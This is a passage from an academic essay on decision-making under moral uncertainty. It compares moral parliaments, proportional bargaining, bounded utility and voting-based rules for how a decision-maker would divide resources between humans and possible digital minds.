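Under ordinary majority voting, ninety delegates have no reason to concede anything to ten. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this the tyranny of the majority and propose *proportional chances voting* to avoid it. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so ten votes out of a hundred give an option a 10% chance. The large group then has a reason to make concessions to the small one, to remove a 10% chance of an outcome it dreads. Before the vote, delegates can trade their votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.

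A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost no delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore keep the lottery imaginary, as Bostrom did. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will follow, but the person deciding then takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never do.

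Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs, 10% in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, a few strongly oppose the clams and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Their conclusion depends on a prediction about how imaginary delegates would negotiate. If the delegates struck no deals, the pie could come first with 40% of the vote.

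Newberry and Ord argue that such a parliament is less prone to fanaticism than MEC, because a theory's influence depends only on its credence. Delegates can concentrate that influence on the motions they care about most, but they don't gain more by treating every motion as momentous. However, choices made this way can be circular, as Ursula's were. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, too timid or intransitive, and they regard circularity as almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism.

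*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a case that is harder for the parliament. Suppose there is only one decision to make, and option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory but a tiny bit better on a slightly more probable theory. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. One commenter suggested adding dummy motions that nobody will carry out, so that the first theory's delegates can give up their votes on these in exchange for votes for B. He called this fix "quite ugly", and it would make the outcome depend on which dummy motions someone invented.

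### The standard case in parliament

In a parliament of a hundred members, ninety represent the human-favouring theory and ten represent the impartial one. If they make no deal, ninety vote to give humans everything (x = 1) and ten vote to give digital minds everything (x = 0). The delegates see this as a 90% chance of the first outcome and a 10% chance of the second.

On the linear version, both sides value that lottery the same as a guaranteed 90–10 split, as with the coin toss in the last section. The human-favouring delegates gain from a guarantee only if x is above 0.9, and the others gain only if it is below 0.9, so no deal benefits both. Humans then get everything, because the person follows the ninety votes. The ten delegates believed they had a one-in-ten chance of winning when they had none. Both groups would have accepted the split as readily as the lottery, so whether digital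 minds get a tenth or nothing depends on how the procedure treats a tie between the two.

In the satiable version, the delegates have a lot of room to trade. A human share of 0.01% secures 0.9 of the value humans could ever get, about the same as the lottery. The human-favouring delegates therefore prefer any guaranteed human share above 0.01% to the lottery, and the impartial delegates prefer any guaranteed human share below 90% to the lottery. Where the share falls between those limits depends on how the delegates bargain.

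| How the delegates settle (satiable version) | Human share | Human-favouring value secured |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial delegates make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 0.01% | 90% |
| Nash rule, equal bargaining power | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| Nash rule, bargaining power in proportion to credence | 3.0% | 99.96% |
| Human-favouring delegates make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 90% | 99.999% |
| No deal | 100% | 100% |

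Newberry and Ord do not choose among formal bargaining rules. On LessWrong, contributors discussed whether a theory with more delegates should also have more bargaining power. One argued that a fallback lottery already reflects the difference in credence, so no further advantage is needed. The same contributor later called this an over-simplification that holds only between two delegates, because in a full parliament every delegate bargains and a theory's power grows with its number of delegates. In the standard case, humans get either 1% or 3%, depending on which view is used.

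Humans end up with a much smaller share of the resources here than the egoist does in Bostrom's example. In his parliament, the majority gets most of what it wants and keeps most of the resources, but on the satiable theory it can get most of what it wants without most of the resources. The human-favouring delegates would gain almost nothing from a bigger share and lose almost everything if humans got nothing, so they will give up a large share of the resources to avoid a 10% chance of that outcome.

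The result also depends on who writes the motion. If the only options are everything for humans or everything for digital minds, delegates have no compromise to vote for and humans get everything. Newberry and Ord help by letting delegates add options to a motion, but otherwise they leave the wording and scale of motions to common sense. They would convene a parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. This doesn't settle how much a parliament should decide at once, which is the small-worlds problem again.

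In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that he had no rule for setting the agenda and no full definition of the blackmail between delegates that he wanted to forbid. Honest voting can have a similar effect to blackmail. Suppose the motion includes the forced-labour policy, which is worth 1.01 on the linear human-favouring theory and −100 on the impartial one, where the impartial theory's best division is worth 1. The ninety delegates sincerely prefer this policy, so without a deal the lottery is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1 = −89.9 on the impartial theory. The ten will help vote everything to humans if the ninety drop the forced labour. The ninety gain too, since giving everything to humans is worth 1 on their theory, which is more than 0.9 × 1.01. This is better than my favourite theory, which would impose the forced labour, but the delegates for digital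 minds have used all their influence to prevent misery, and digital minds get no resources.

### Dividing resources by credence

One could instead give each theory a share of the budget proportional to its credence, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call *Proportionality*. In their motivating case, Torn Up, a donor is giving away her fortune and finds two theories plausible. On one, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and on the other, she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money according to her credences.

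Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) almost never recommends dividing resources in proportion to credence. Suppose a donor has 60% credence that a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens, and 40% credence that the reverse is true. If d is the percentage of her budget that goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so she should spend everything on deworming.

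Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a split is attractive in this case because neither charity helps or hinders the other and the donation is high-stakes on both theories. But Greaves notes that people feel the same pull towards splitting when they are unsure about facts, such as which of two charities is more effective, and bargaining between moral theories gives no support for splitting then. Greaves therefore considers the wish to hedge weak evidence for a special rule about moral doubt.

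Proportionality also gives no guidance when the options cannot be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. And it can be disastrous in a *Jackson case*, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, where a person ought to choose an option she knows is not the best because trying for the best would be reckless. In the usual example, a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with equal odds of being in either. Blocking the right shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills ten, so she should block neither. Susan's choice, with one vial of medicine and two patients, is a moral version of this case.

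Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the mine case to test Proportionality. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. The decision-maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which the lives count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
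| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If she gives each theory half the bricks, she partly blocks both shafts and washes debris into them. Every animal dies, which is the worst outcome on both views.

Their solution, *Moral Marketplace Theory*, gives an imaginary representative of each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or sign contracts that benefit both sides. If several contracts would benefit both sides, the Nash rule picks one, with the proportional split as the disagreement point. If the options cannot be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead. In the mine, a fair coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, while blocking neither shaft is worth 16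 and 8, so the representatives agree to block neither.

Trade also prevents waste. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people wrongs them. Without trade, half her money would fund fertility treatment and the other half contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets. Similar waste could occur if one representative paid to create digital minds and the other paid to prevent their creation.

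### Why digital minds get a tenth

In the standard case, Proportionality gives humans 90% and digital minds 10%, whatever K is. This looks wasteful in the satiable version. Cutting the human share from 90% to 1% would reduce value on the human-favouring theory by about a tenth of a percentage point, while raising digital minds' share from 10% to 99%.

The bargaining stage does not change this, because the budget is fixed and one representative would lose from any move away from 90–10. With the same credences and values, the parliament reached 1% or 3% because its human-favouring delegates faced a 10% chance of humans getting nothing. The marketplace gives them control of 90% of the budget rather than a 90% chance of controlling all of it, so they have no such risk to insure against.

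Moral Marketplace Theory uses both arrangements, so its answer can reverse depending on which divisions are allowed. Suppose the government must choose one of three policies: everything for humans, everything for digital minds, or 0.01% for humans and the rest for digital minds. Each representative now holds a lottery ticket. On the satiable theory, the lottery is worth 0.89999 and the compromise 0.9, so even the human-favouring representative would agree to the compromise. If the representatives can also agree on a lottery, the Nash rule gives the compromise a 55% chance and everything for humans a 45% chance. Under the version of Moral Marketplace Theory that replaces a lottery with its most likely outcome, the government adopts the compromise. Humans thus get 90% if officials can choose any division, but 0.01% if they must choose from this list.

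Bargaining does change the division when there are several kinds of resource. In the earlier example, Earth matters most on the linear human-favouring theory, and everything beyond it matters most on the impartial one. Each theory's representative starts with a credence-sized share of both. The human-favouring representative trades resources beyond Earth for the other's tenth of Earth, and under the Nash rule with equal power, humans end up with all of Earth and about 45% of the rest. When the disagreement point was the worst outcome on each theory, they got only Earth. Humans do much better when bargaining starts from ownership, because digital minds begin with only a tenth of the resources and have to trade for more.

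### Fanaticism and demandingness

Kaczmarek and colleagues say their approach avoids both of these problems. They have a good case on fanaticism, because multiplying all of a theory's values by ten doesn't change how the resources are divided, as with any use of the Nash rule. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an early version of the same proposal, gives the example of a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. A donor who has almost no credence in the religion gives its representative almost no money. The marketplace limits the influence of such theories but doesn't ignore them, so someone who gives 1% credence to each of a dozen strange theories spends 12% of her money on them.

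Plant also argues that fanaticism is worse under moral uncertainty than under empirical uncertainty. In one case, a person can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In another, she can either save one life or convert someone to a religion in which she has one-in-a-million credence, and according to which the conversion is worth a billion lives. The long shot seems reasonable to him in the first case and a mistake in the second, although MEC treats them alike. Many people will share his reaction, but it may come from suspecting that the religion deserves far less credence than one in a million. The reaction also has little bearing on an impartial theory with 10% credence, which is not a long shot.

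The argument about demandingness is less secure. Plant imagines someone with 10% credence in Singer's demanding view of giving and 90% in a common-sense view on which giving is admirable but optional. Under MEC, she should give nearly everything she can spare. In the marketplace, the representative of Singer's view gives away a tenth and the common-sense representative adds a little, so she gives slightly more than 10%.

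Kaczmarek and colleagues say that if the common-sense representative does not care whether his share goes to charity or to a new car, both uses are acceptable. But one of the four conditions behind the Nash rule excludes an option if another is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Giving the whole sum to charity is better in this way than buying the car, so the condition seems to require the sacrifice they want to make optional. They avoid this because their representatives sign only contracts that benefit both sides, and the indifferent one gains nothing by signing.

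This matters for digital minds if the human-favouring theory has a hard ceiling. Suppose humans reach all the value they can have at 1% of resources. The theory's representative is then indifferent among human shares from 1% to 90%, and the decision-maker may give digital minds anything from 10% to 99%. On the smooth satiable version, raising the human share from 1% to 90% adds a tenth of a percentage point of value for humans, and the decision-maker must leave them with 90%. A theory of moral uncertainty should not give such different answers depending on whether a benefit is tiny or exactly zero.

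### Worldview diversification in practice

Some philanthropists already spend money in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, which directed the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, divided its funds among different "worldviews", each combining moral and factual assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, described this as "putting significant resources behind each worldview" that one finds plausible. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this rationale imprecise and say the practice only appears to match Proportionality.

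Plant separates two reasons for spreading money across causes. A total utilitarian with no moral doubt might diversify because the first grants to a cause do more good than later ones. The second reason is moral doubt, which he illustrates with someone who has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view. The first view implies that she should fund work against extinction, and the second that she should help the global poor. Under MEC she would put everything into reducing extinction risk even if her credence in total utilitarianism were 1%, whereas under internal bargaining she would give 60% to extinction risk and 40% to the global poor. A foundation that adopted the marketplace and had 10% credence in an impartial view that prioritized digital minds would spend a tenth of its budget on them.

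Plant raises a problem about learning. He imagines someone whose credences are 40% and 60%, and who suspects that further study would bring both to 50%. One representative would gain from the study and the other would lose, so they would disagree about whether she should do it. The example is slightly inconsistent, because someone who expects to end up at 50% should already be there, but correcting it makes the problem worse. If her expected credences after study equal her present ones, then on linear theories neither representative expects a larger share, and the study only uses up time. MEC can justify paying for research into whether the impartial theory is true, since a better-informed choice has a higher expected value. The marketplace so far offers no equivalent justification, and Plant leaves the problem open.

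### Parliaments in software

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, which Derek Shiller announced for the research group Rethink Priorities in July 2024, lets users fill a parliament with delegates representing different worldviews and choose how the delegates make decisions. Each worldview has importance scores from 0 to 1 for matters such as which animals count, whether future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The tool includes 19 invented charitable projects, each with a chance of success and a *scale*, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and one valued all its effects.

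Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarian. The "my favourite theory" method concentrated the money on reducing global catastrophic risks, while MEC split it between AI risk and shrimp welfare. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. The marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money most widely. The budgets therefore differed greatly even though the delegates and their values stayed the same, and Rethink Priorities concluded that the choice of method adds another layer of uncertainty.

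In another test, the team made one project, a campaign to raise public awareness of existential threats, ten times larger. The project became a favourite under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting, in which delegates back every option they find acceptable. The Nash result is consistent with the claim that the Nash rule ignores K, because K multiplies all of a theory's values by the same factor, whereas scaling up one project makes it better than its competitors on the same theory. In a real budget with many uses, a discovery that digital minds are cheaper to run would likewise make one use better relative to the others, so even the Nash rule could respond by moving money to them from other causes.

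A later version of the tool covers farmed animals, with delegates who disagree about how likely chickens, fish, shrimp and insects are to be sentient and how much welfare each can have. When the delegates had to give all the money to one group, shrimp won under both ranked-choice voting and a Borda vote, which scores each option by its place in every delegate's ranking. Neither method uses the size of the stakes, so beings of doubtful sentience can win without swamping. Rethink Priorities warns that its figures for sentience and welfare are contentious and offers the result only as a proof of concept.

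Other researchers have replaced the delegates' fixed scores with language models that debate each other. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a system called ADEPT in which each model plays a persona with its own ethical outlook, such as a deontologist, a consequentialist or a disability rights advocate. He ran two debates, each with six personas, about which patients should get scarce ventilators. The panels differed only in two seats, which went to a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist in one debate and to a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the other. Comparing the debates tests how a panel's membership affects the outcome, and in a moral parliament membership should depend on credence.

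The models' judgements may also shift during the debate. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that language models reach more utilitarian judgements in groups than alone, so a parliament of such models could lean towards the impartial theory regardless of how many seats that theory holds.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also finds that the form of the exchange affects the verdict. In one experiment, pairs of models judged 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum, with up to four rounds to agree on each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed at once on 66.1% of the cases and never agreed on 9.4%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed at once on 53.6% and never on 17.4%. These models are now old, and the experiment gave none of them a moral theory to represent, so it measures how models change their minds more than how delegates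 would bargain. Present-day AI systems might also not be neutral delegates in a dispute over what digital minds should get.

### Does a vague procedure hide swamping?

Critics can object that a moral parliament seems to avoid swamping only because nobody has said exactly how it works. The best evidence for this comes from Newberry and Ord themselves, who show that the rival methods can all be recast as parliaments. MEC is a parliament that uses range voting, in which delegates score every option, the highest total wins, and nobody may make deals or vote strategically. If the delegates score honestly on a common scale, then with K = 1,000 the ten impartial delegates give 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 points to digital minds, while the ninety others give humans 90, so humans get nothing, as before. Someone who says only that she would consult her moral parliament has not ruled out this result.

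The natural reply is to specify the procedure as proportional chances voting with free negotiation. K then never enters the calculation, and the human-favouring delegates never accept a deal worth less to them than their 90% chance of getting everything. In the standard case, this guarantees about 90% of the possible value on their theory, whereas under MEC that value falls to 65% at K = 100,000 and to zero at K = 810,000. This protects against swamping, but the guarantee covers value rather than resources. On the satiable version, 0.01% of resources is enough to meet it.

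But a precise procedure can also reveal new ways for an unlikely theory to win. Newberry and Ord say it makes no difference whether ninety delegates represent one theory or ten variants that agree about the choice at hand. Suppose instead that the ten variants all want humans to have everything but disagree about how to use it. Each variant's plan gets nine votes, and giving everything to digital minds gets ten. The human-favouring delegates have little reason to unite behind one plan, because they believe that a lottery will follow in which humans have a 90% chance however their votes are spread. The person then follows the option with the most votes and gives digital minds everything, although the theory favouring this has only 10% credence and the stakes played no part in the result. Holding a real lottery would prevent this, as would voting on the human share first and on its use afterwards.

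## Limiting how much value a theory can claim

Bargaining and moral parliaments replace the credence-weighted sum with a negotiation. Other remedies keep the sum, or something close to it, and change what goes in. Two versions of the linear standard case are enough to test them. In one, the decision-maker gives the impartial theory 10% credence and K is 1,000. In the other, her credence is only 0.01% and K is a million. In both, the impartial theory can add up to 100 to the sum and the human-favouring theory at most 1, so MEC leaves humans with nothing. (The second version needs the larger K because at 0.01% credence MEC gives humans everything until K passes 9,999.)

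### A ceiling on value

The simplest limit is a cap on K itself. If the cap is B, MEC uses B wherever K would be larger. At 10% credence, humans then get everything if B is below 9 and nothing if it is above. A cap of 100 therefore still leaves them with nothing, though it may sound strict for a theory whose stakes could be astronomical. At 0.01% credence, any cap below 9,999 gives humans everything, so a cap of 100 protects them from the less probable theory but not from the more probable one.

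One could instead keep the scale unchanged but cap the total, so that digital lives add their full value until the total reaches a ceiling B and nothing after that. With K at 1,000 and a ceiling of 100, digital minds reach the ceiling with a tenth of the budget, and humans keep the other 90%. Under this cap, humans keep more as digital minds need fewer resources to run, because reaching the ceiling takes less of the budget. With K at a million, humans keep 99.99%. These splits require a divisible budget. If the government has to give everything to one side, humans get it at 10% credence only if the ceiling is below 9.

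A ceiling fits badly with the reasons for holding an impartial theory. Baker takes up the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each one's wellbeing matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. Under a ceiling, whether a digital mind's happiness matters would depend on how many other happy minds exist. If minds elsewhere had already filled the ceiling, digital minds would lose even their tenth.

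Baker's point that any credence in an uncapped theory brings fanaticism back applies here too. Suppose the decision-maker is 99% sure that value is capped at 9 if an impartial theory is true. She then has 9.9% credence in the bounded version and 0.1% in the unbounded one. At K = 1,000, the unbounded version alone can add 1 to the sum. The human-favouring theory can add at most 0.9, so humans get nothing.

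Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's own utility must have an upper limit. If a moral theory's values describe what it would be fitting for a person to want, moral value would have a limit too. Baker grants this second step for the sake of argument but doubts that a rational person's utility must be limited. It seems rational to value each extra happy day of life as much as the last and to be risk-neutral in pursuing such days, and a person who does both has unbounded utility.

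### A cautious decision-maker

The limit could belong to the decision-maker instead. She accepts every theory's values at full size, then converts them into utilities that level off, because she is averse to risk. Baker considers this a plausible answer to fanaticism and illustrates it with

U(v) = 100 × tanh(v/100)

where tanh is a function that rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. A value of 10 becomes 9.97 and a value of a million becomes 100. In his example with a fanatical theory at 0.00001 credence, the moderate theory's option now wins by 9.97 to 5.

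In the standard case, a unit of budget adds about 0.9 on the human side and 0.1K/cosh²(K(1 − x)/100) on the digital side. These are equal when

1 − x = (100/K) × arccosh(√(K/9))

At K = 1,000, this gives humans 70% and digital minds 30%. In the version with 0.01% credence, humans get 99.97%. Both versions therefore protect humans, but at 10% credence the human share changes oddly as K grows. It is 100% while K is below 9, drops to zero just above that, stays there until K is about 230, and then rises to 96% at K = 10,000. It is hard to think of a moral reason why humans should get nothing when digital minds are 100 times as efficient but almost everything when they are 10,000 times as efficient.

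One of Baker's two objections is that levelling off hides large differences in stakes. Suppose 100,000 is at stake on a theory with 49% credence and 10,000 on a rival with 51%. Both become 100, so the cautious rule follows the rival, although ten times as much is at stake on the other theory. A different utility function would fix this case but have the same problem near its own upper limit.

The other objection is that a person who is unsure about morality should also be unsure how much caution is appropriate. Suppose she divides her credence between MEC and the cautious rule. As a theory's stakes grow, the gap between the options grows without limit according to MEC but hardly changes according to the cautious rule, so choosing the cautious rule ignores the side with more at stake. Nobody has a settled method for handling this second-level doubt. Baker suggests that a defender of the cautious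 rule could say that people should follow the correct decision rule even if they don't know which it is. Harman and Weatherson say the same about morality itself, so the defender would have to explain why the claim holds for decision rules but not for ethics.

### Ignoring small credences

Another proposal is to drop any theory whose credence falls below a cut-off. This doesn't help if our credence in the high-stakes theory is 10%, because a cut-off high enough to exclude it would also make house insurance pointless. If our credence is 0.01%, any cut-off above that excludes the theory, and humans keep all the resources.

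The result depends on how the decision-maker counts theories, as it did under "my favourite theory". An impartial theory with 10% credence might have a thousand variants with 0.01% each. If the cut-off applies to each variant, it excludes the whole 10%.

Baker also cites three objections from work on factual risk. Yoaav Isaacs points out that ignoring small probabilities would mean treating a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as a sure penny. Petra Kosonen argues that someone who ignores small probabilities will either choose plainly inferior options or accept a series of trades that is sure to lose her money. Pietro Cibinel argues that the approach either fails to stop fanaticism or leads to circular preferences. Isaacs's case is the most worrying for digital minds, because a policy would count as harmless even if a theory with 0.01% credence implied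 that it would be a catastrophe for billions of them.

### Weighting risk and excluding what one knows to be false

Lara Buchak's theory changes the weight a probability gets. The value of a gamble with two possible outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the difference between the two, where p is the better outcome's probability. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for 10 units or nothing is worth 2.5 units instead of 5.

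In the standard case, this reduces the impartial theory's weight from 10% to 1%. Humans keep most of the budget until K passes 99, instead of 9, but they still get nothing at K = 1,000. A weight of 0.01% becomes one in a hundred million, so humans keep practically everything at K = a million and lose it only once K is above about a hundred million. Baker's general point is that high enough stakes can overcome any weight above zero. If the function reduces small probabilities to exactly zero, the objections to ignoring small credences apply.

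Risk aversion also works against humans when digital minds might suffer. Under the forced-labour policy, the bad outcome is the one with 10% probability, and a person with r(p) = p² gives it a weight of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. She therefore gives less weight than MEC does to what digital minds could enjoy and more to what they could suffer. Many people would welcome that, but it doesn't protect human interests as such.

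On knowledge-first decision theory, a person may exclude a possibility that she knows to be false, even if she still gives it some credence. She knows that Pascal's mugger has no secret powers, so she keeps her wallet. But she may not exclude an impartial theory in which she has 10% credence, because she does not know that it is false. If her credence is 0.01%, it is less clear whether she knows this. Philosophers commonly hold that someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten thousand does not know that she will lose. If they are right, having a low credence in a theory is not enough to know that it is false.

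Baker argues that we do not know that all high-stakes theories are false. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe took absolute prohibitions seriously, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should govern many present choices, may follow from total utilitarianism. He also points to theories that are scaled-up copies of ordinary ones, like Greaves and Ord's "hysterical" theories. A copy gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, so we cannot use the usual tests of a moral theory to tell it from the original.

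He also argues from margins of error. Someone who glances at a hall containing exactly fifty people doesn't know that there are at least fifty, because she would probably have thought so if there had been forty-nine. Similarly, someone who rejects a scaled-up theory as fanatical doesn't know that it is false if it lies just over the line for fanaticism, because she would also have rejected one just under it. This seems right about theories close to the line. But it doesn't show that she fails to know that a theory a billion times past the line is false, and those theories do the most swamping.

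### Desires in place of a theory's values

The remedies so far start from how much value a theory assigns to an option. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, starts from how much the decision-maker would want the option if she supposed the theory to be true. If d(A|T₁) is her desire for option A on the supposition that the first theory is true, she picks the option with the highest value of

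p₁ × d(A|T₁) + p₂ × d(A|T₂) + … + pₙ × d(A|Tₙ)

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner choosing between a malaria charity and close relatives. She has 40% credence in an impartial view, on which giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to her relatives is worth 10, and 60% credence in a family-centred view, on which they are worth 40 and 60. MEC favours the charity by 424 to 40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if she were convinced of the impartial view, her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 70, and her desire to give to her relatives would have a strength of 45, because she would still love them. If her desires on the family-centred view match its values, her desires weighted by credence come to 52 for the charity and 54 for her relatives, so she gives the money to her relatives.

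Makins defends the change by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues define the appropriate option as the one that "a rational and morally conscientious agent" would prefer, and they assume that her preferences follow whichever theory is under consideration. Makins replies that real people compromise between morality and the other things they care about, and that decision theory, which tells people how to pursue their ends, gives no grounds for calling this irrational. A person can therefore accept that, on the impartial theory, the digital minds' gain would matter a thousand times as much as the humans' loss, and still want the gain only five times as much as they want to avoid the loss.

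In the linear standard case, that ratio of desires takes the place of K. At 10% credence, humans keep everything if the ratio is below 9. At 0.01%, it only has to be below 9,999, as it probably is for almost everyone. But the rule allows any ratio, so humans are safe from a 10% theory only if the decision-maker's concern for digital minds happens to be modest. Makins accepts that some people's choices would still be swamped, but finds this less troubling because those people would want the high-stakes option that much.

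The drawback is that the rule sets no minimum for how much a person must care. Someone who would be indifferent to digital suffering even if she were convinced that it mattered fully can still satisfy the rule. Makins says that such a person may deserve moral criticism but is not irrational. The rule therefore does not tell a government how it ought to divide resources. Self-interest also counts whichever theory is supposed true. A human official who supposed the impartial theory true would still want her own children to eat, and a digital official would want its copies to keep running, so the two could divide the budget differently even with the same credences and facts.

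Makins's proposal may also fail to prevent swamping, depending on how moral judgements motivate people. On a strong view that J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, anyone who judges an act right is bound to be moved to do it, whatever else she wants. Makins concedes that swamping returns if this view is true. He adds that people who hold it have little reason to object to swamping, and that his proposal is compatible with the weaker view that moral judgements always provide some motivation.

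In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross make a related proposal with a constraint that Makins leaves out. They hold that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to preferences that are themselves permissible, and they offer this partly to avoid the demandingness of the dominant views. Its implications for digital minds seem to depend on whether a person who is unsure about impartiality may prefer her own kind, which is close to the question she started with.

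### Rules borrowed from voting

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the charge of fanaticism. It treats moral theories as voters weighted by credence and options as candidates, using the framework economists use to combine the welfare of different people. Like MEC, it assumes that all the theories share one scale. It considers a machine acting for a society, so a theory's credence can be the share of people who support it.

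Their example is a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped in the left room. A utilitarian theory with 99% credence values the left room at −1 and the right at −2. A deontological theory with 1% credence, which requires the robot to save the person who is clearly in danger, values the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. Under MEC the left room totals −100.99 and the right −11.98, so the robot goes right.

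Szabo and colleagues say that a group of theories *dominates* if the final ranking of the options is the one the group would produce alone, and the remaining theories would have produced a different one. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any options and any other theories, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate. They call a rule *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small, and they prove that MEC is Pascalian. Let s be the largest absolute expected score of any option before the addition. The proof adds a theory with credence c that ranks the options in steps of (2s + 1)/c. MEC multiplies these steps by c, which leaves steps of 2s + 1, too large for the other theories to reverse.

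If the choice is between everything for humans and nothing, s is 1 on the human-favouring theory and the steps are 3/c, which is 30 at 10% credence and 30,000 at 0.01%. Any stakes above 9 and 9,999, respectively, would be enough. The theorem shows that no credence is too low for swamping, but it cannot show that any believable theory has stakes that large.

They propose two alternatives. The *highest median* scores each option by its middle value, with at most half the credence on higher values and at most half on lower ones. They prove that it is not fanatical at any credence below 50%. The *k-trimmed mean* removes the theories that give each option its highest and lowest values, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It is not fanatical about theories with credence up to k, but it is above that. With k at 5%, it protects humans from the theory with 0.01% credence but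 not from the one with 10%, which would require a k of at least 10%.

The median protects humans completely in both versions. Its drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that any theory with more than half the credence determines the choice alone, however much is at stake according to the others. In the standard case this makes the median equivalent to "my favourite theory", so it too would impose the forced labour if that were an option. Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming with a moderate k as a compromise and leave the choice of k to later work.

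Their version of trimming needs a repair first, because it removes only whole theories. Take k = 10% and these invented values:

| Theory | Credence | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-favouring | 86% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Impartial, first variant | 9% | 100 | 98 |
| Impartial, second variant | 5% | 99 | 98.5 |

Every theory ranks policy A above policy B. But the first variant gives A its highest value, so trimming removes that variant's 9% credence from A's average, while it removes the second variant's 5% from B's. The averages are then 5.5 for A and 9.3 for B, so the rule picks B. Cutting exactly 10% of the credence from each end, splitting a theory where necessary, would prevent this.

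### Later work on machine ethics

Two recent papers from machine ethics do not offer better protection against high-stakes theories. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil 2026) keeps MEC as the main rule but adjusts the credences separately for each option, depending on the circumstances. A robot that can't reliably predict an action's consequences should give less credence to utilitarianism when evaluating that action. In one example, a reliability score of 0.1 lowers the credence in utilitarianism from 60% to 13% for one option, and it stays at 60% for the other.

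Someone might argue in this way that the effects of giving digital minds everything are hard to predict. If she scores the impartial theory at 0.1 for that option, its credence there falls from 10% to about 1.1%. At K = 1,000, giving digital minds everything is then worth about 11, while giving humans everything is worth 0.9. Giving humans everything would be worth more only if K were below about 82. With the same score, a starting credence of 0.01% and K = 1,000,000, giving digital minds everything is still worth about 10 times as much.

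Szabo and Modgil also prove that MEC with such adjustments can reject an option that every theory prefers, because the two options are scored with different credences. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and consider it a lesson about context rather than a defect. Another of their results is more worrying for a dispute over resources, because it shows that the right contextual scores can turn any starting credences into any others, so whoever sets the scores can settle the outcome.

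*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by how strongly stakeholders believe them instead of summing over them. A lower-ranked theory matters only where every higher-ranked one is indifferent. A theory ranked below the human-favouring one therefore cannot override it, whether its credence is 10% or 0.01%, and digital minds get nothing in the linear case. If humans got all the value they could from exactly 1% of resources, the impartial theory would decide the rest, and digital minds could get 99%. On the smooth satiable version, where additional resources always help humans slightly, digital minds would get nothing.

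The table gives the human share under each rule. Its middle column uses the satiable human-favouring theory.

| Rule | 10% credence, K = 1,000, linear | 10% credence, K = 1,000, satiable | 0.01% credence, K = 1,000,000, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with no limit | 0 | 0.03% | 0 |
| K capped at 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Digital value stops at 100 | 90% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Utility levels off at 100 | 70% | 26% | 99.97% |
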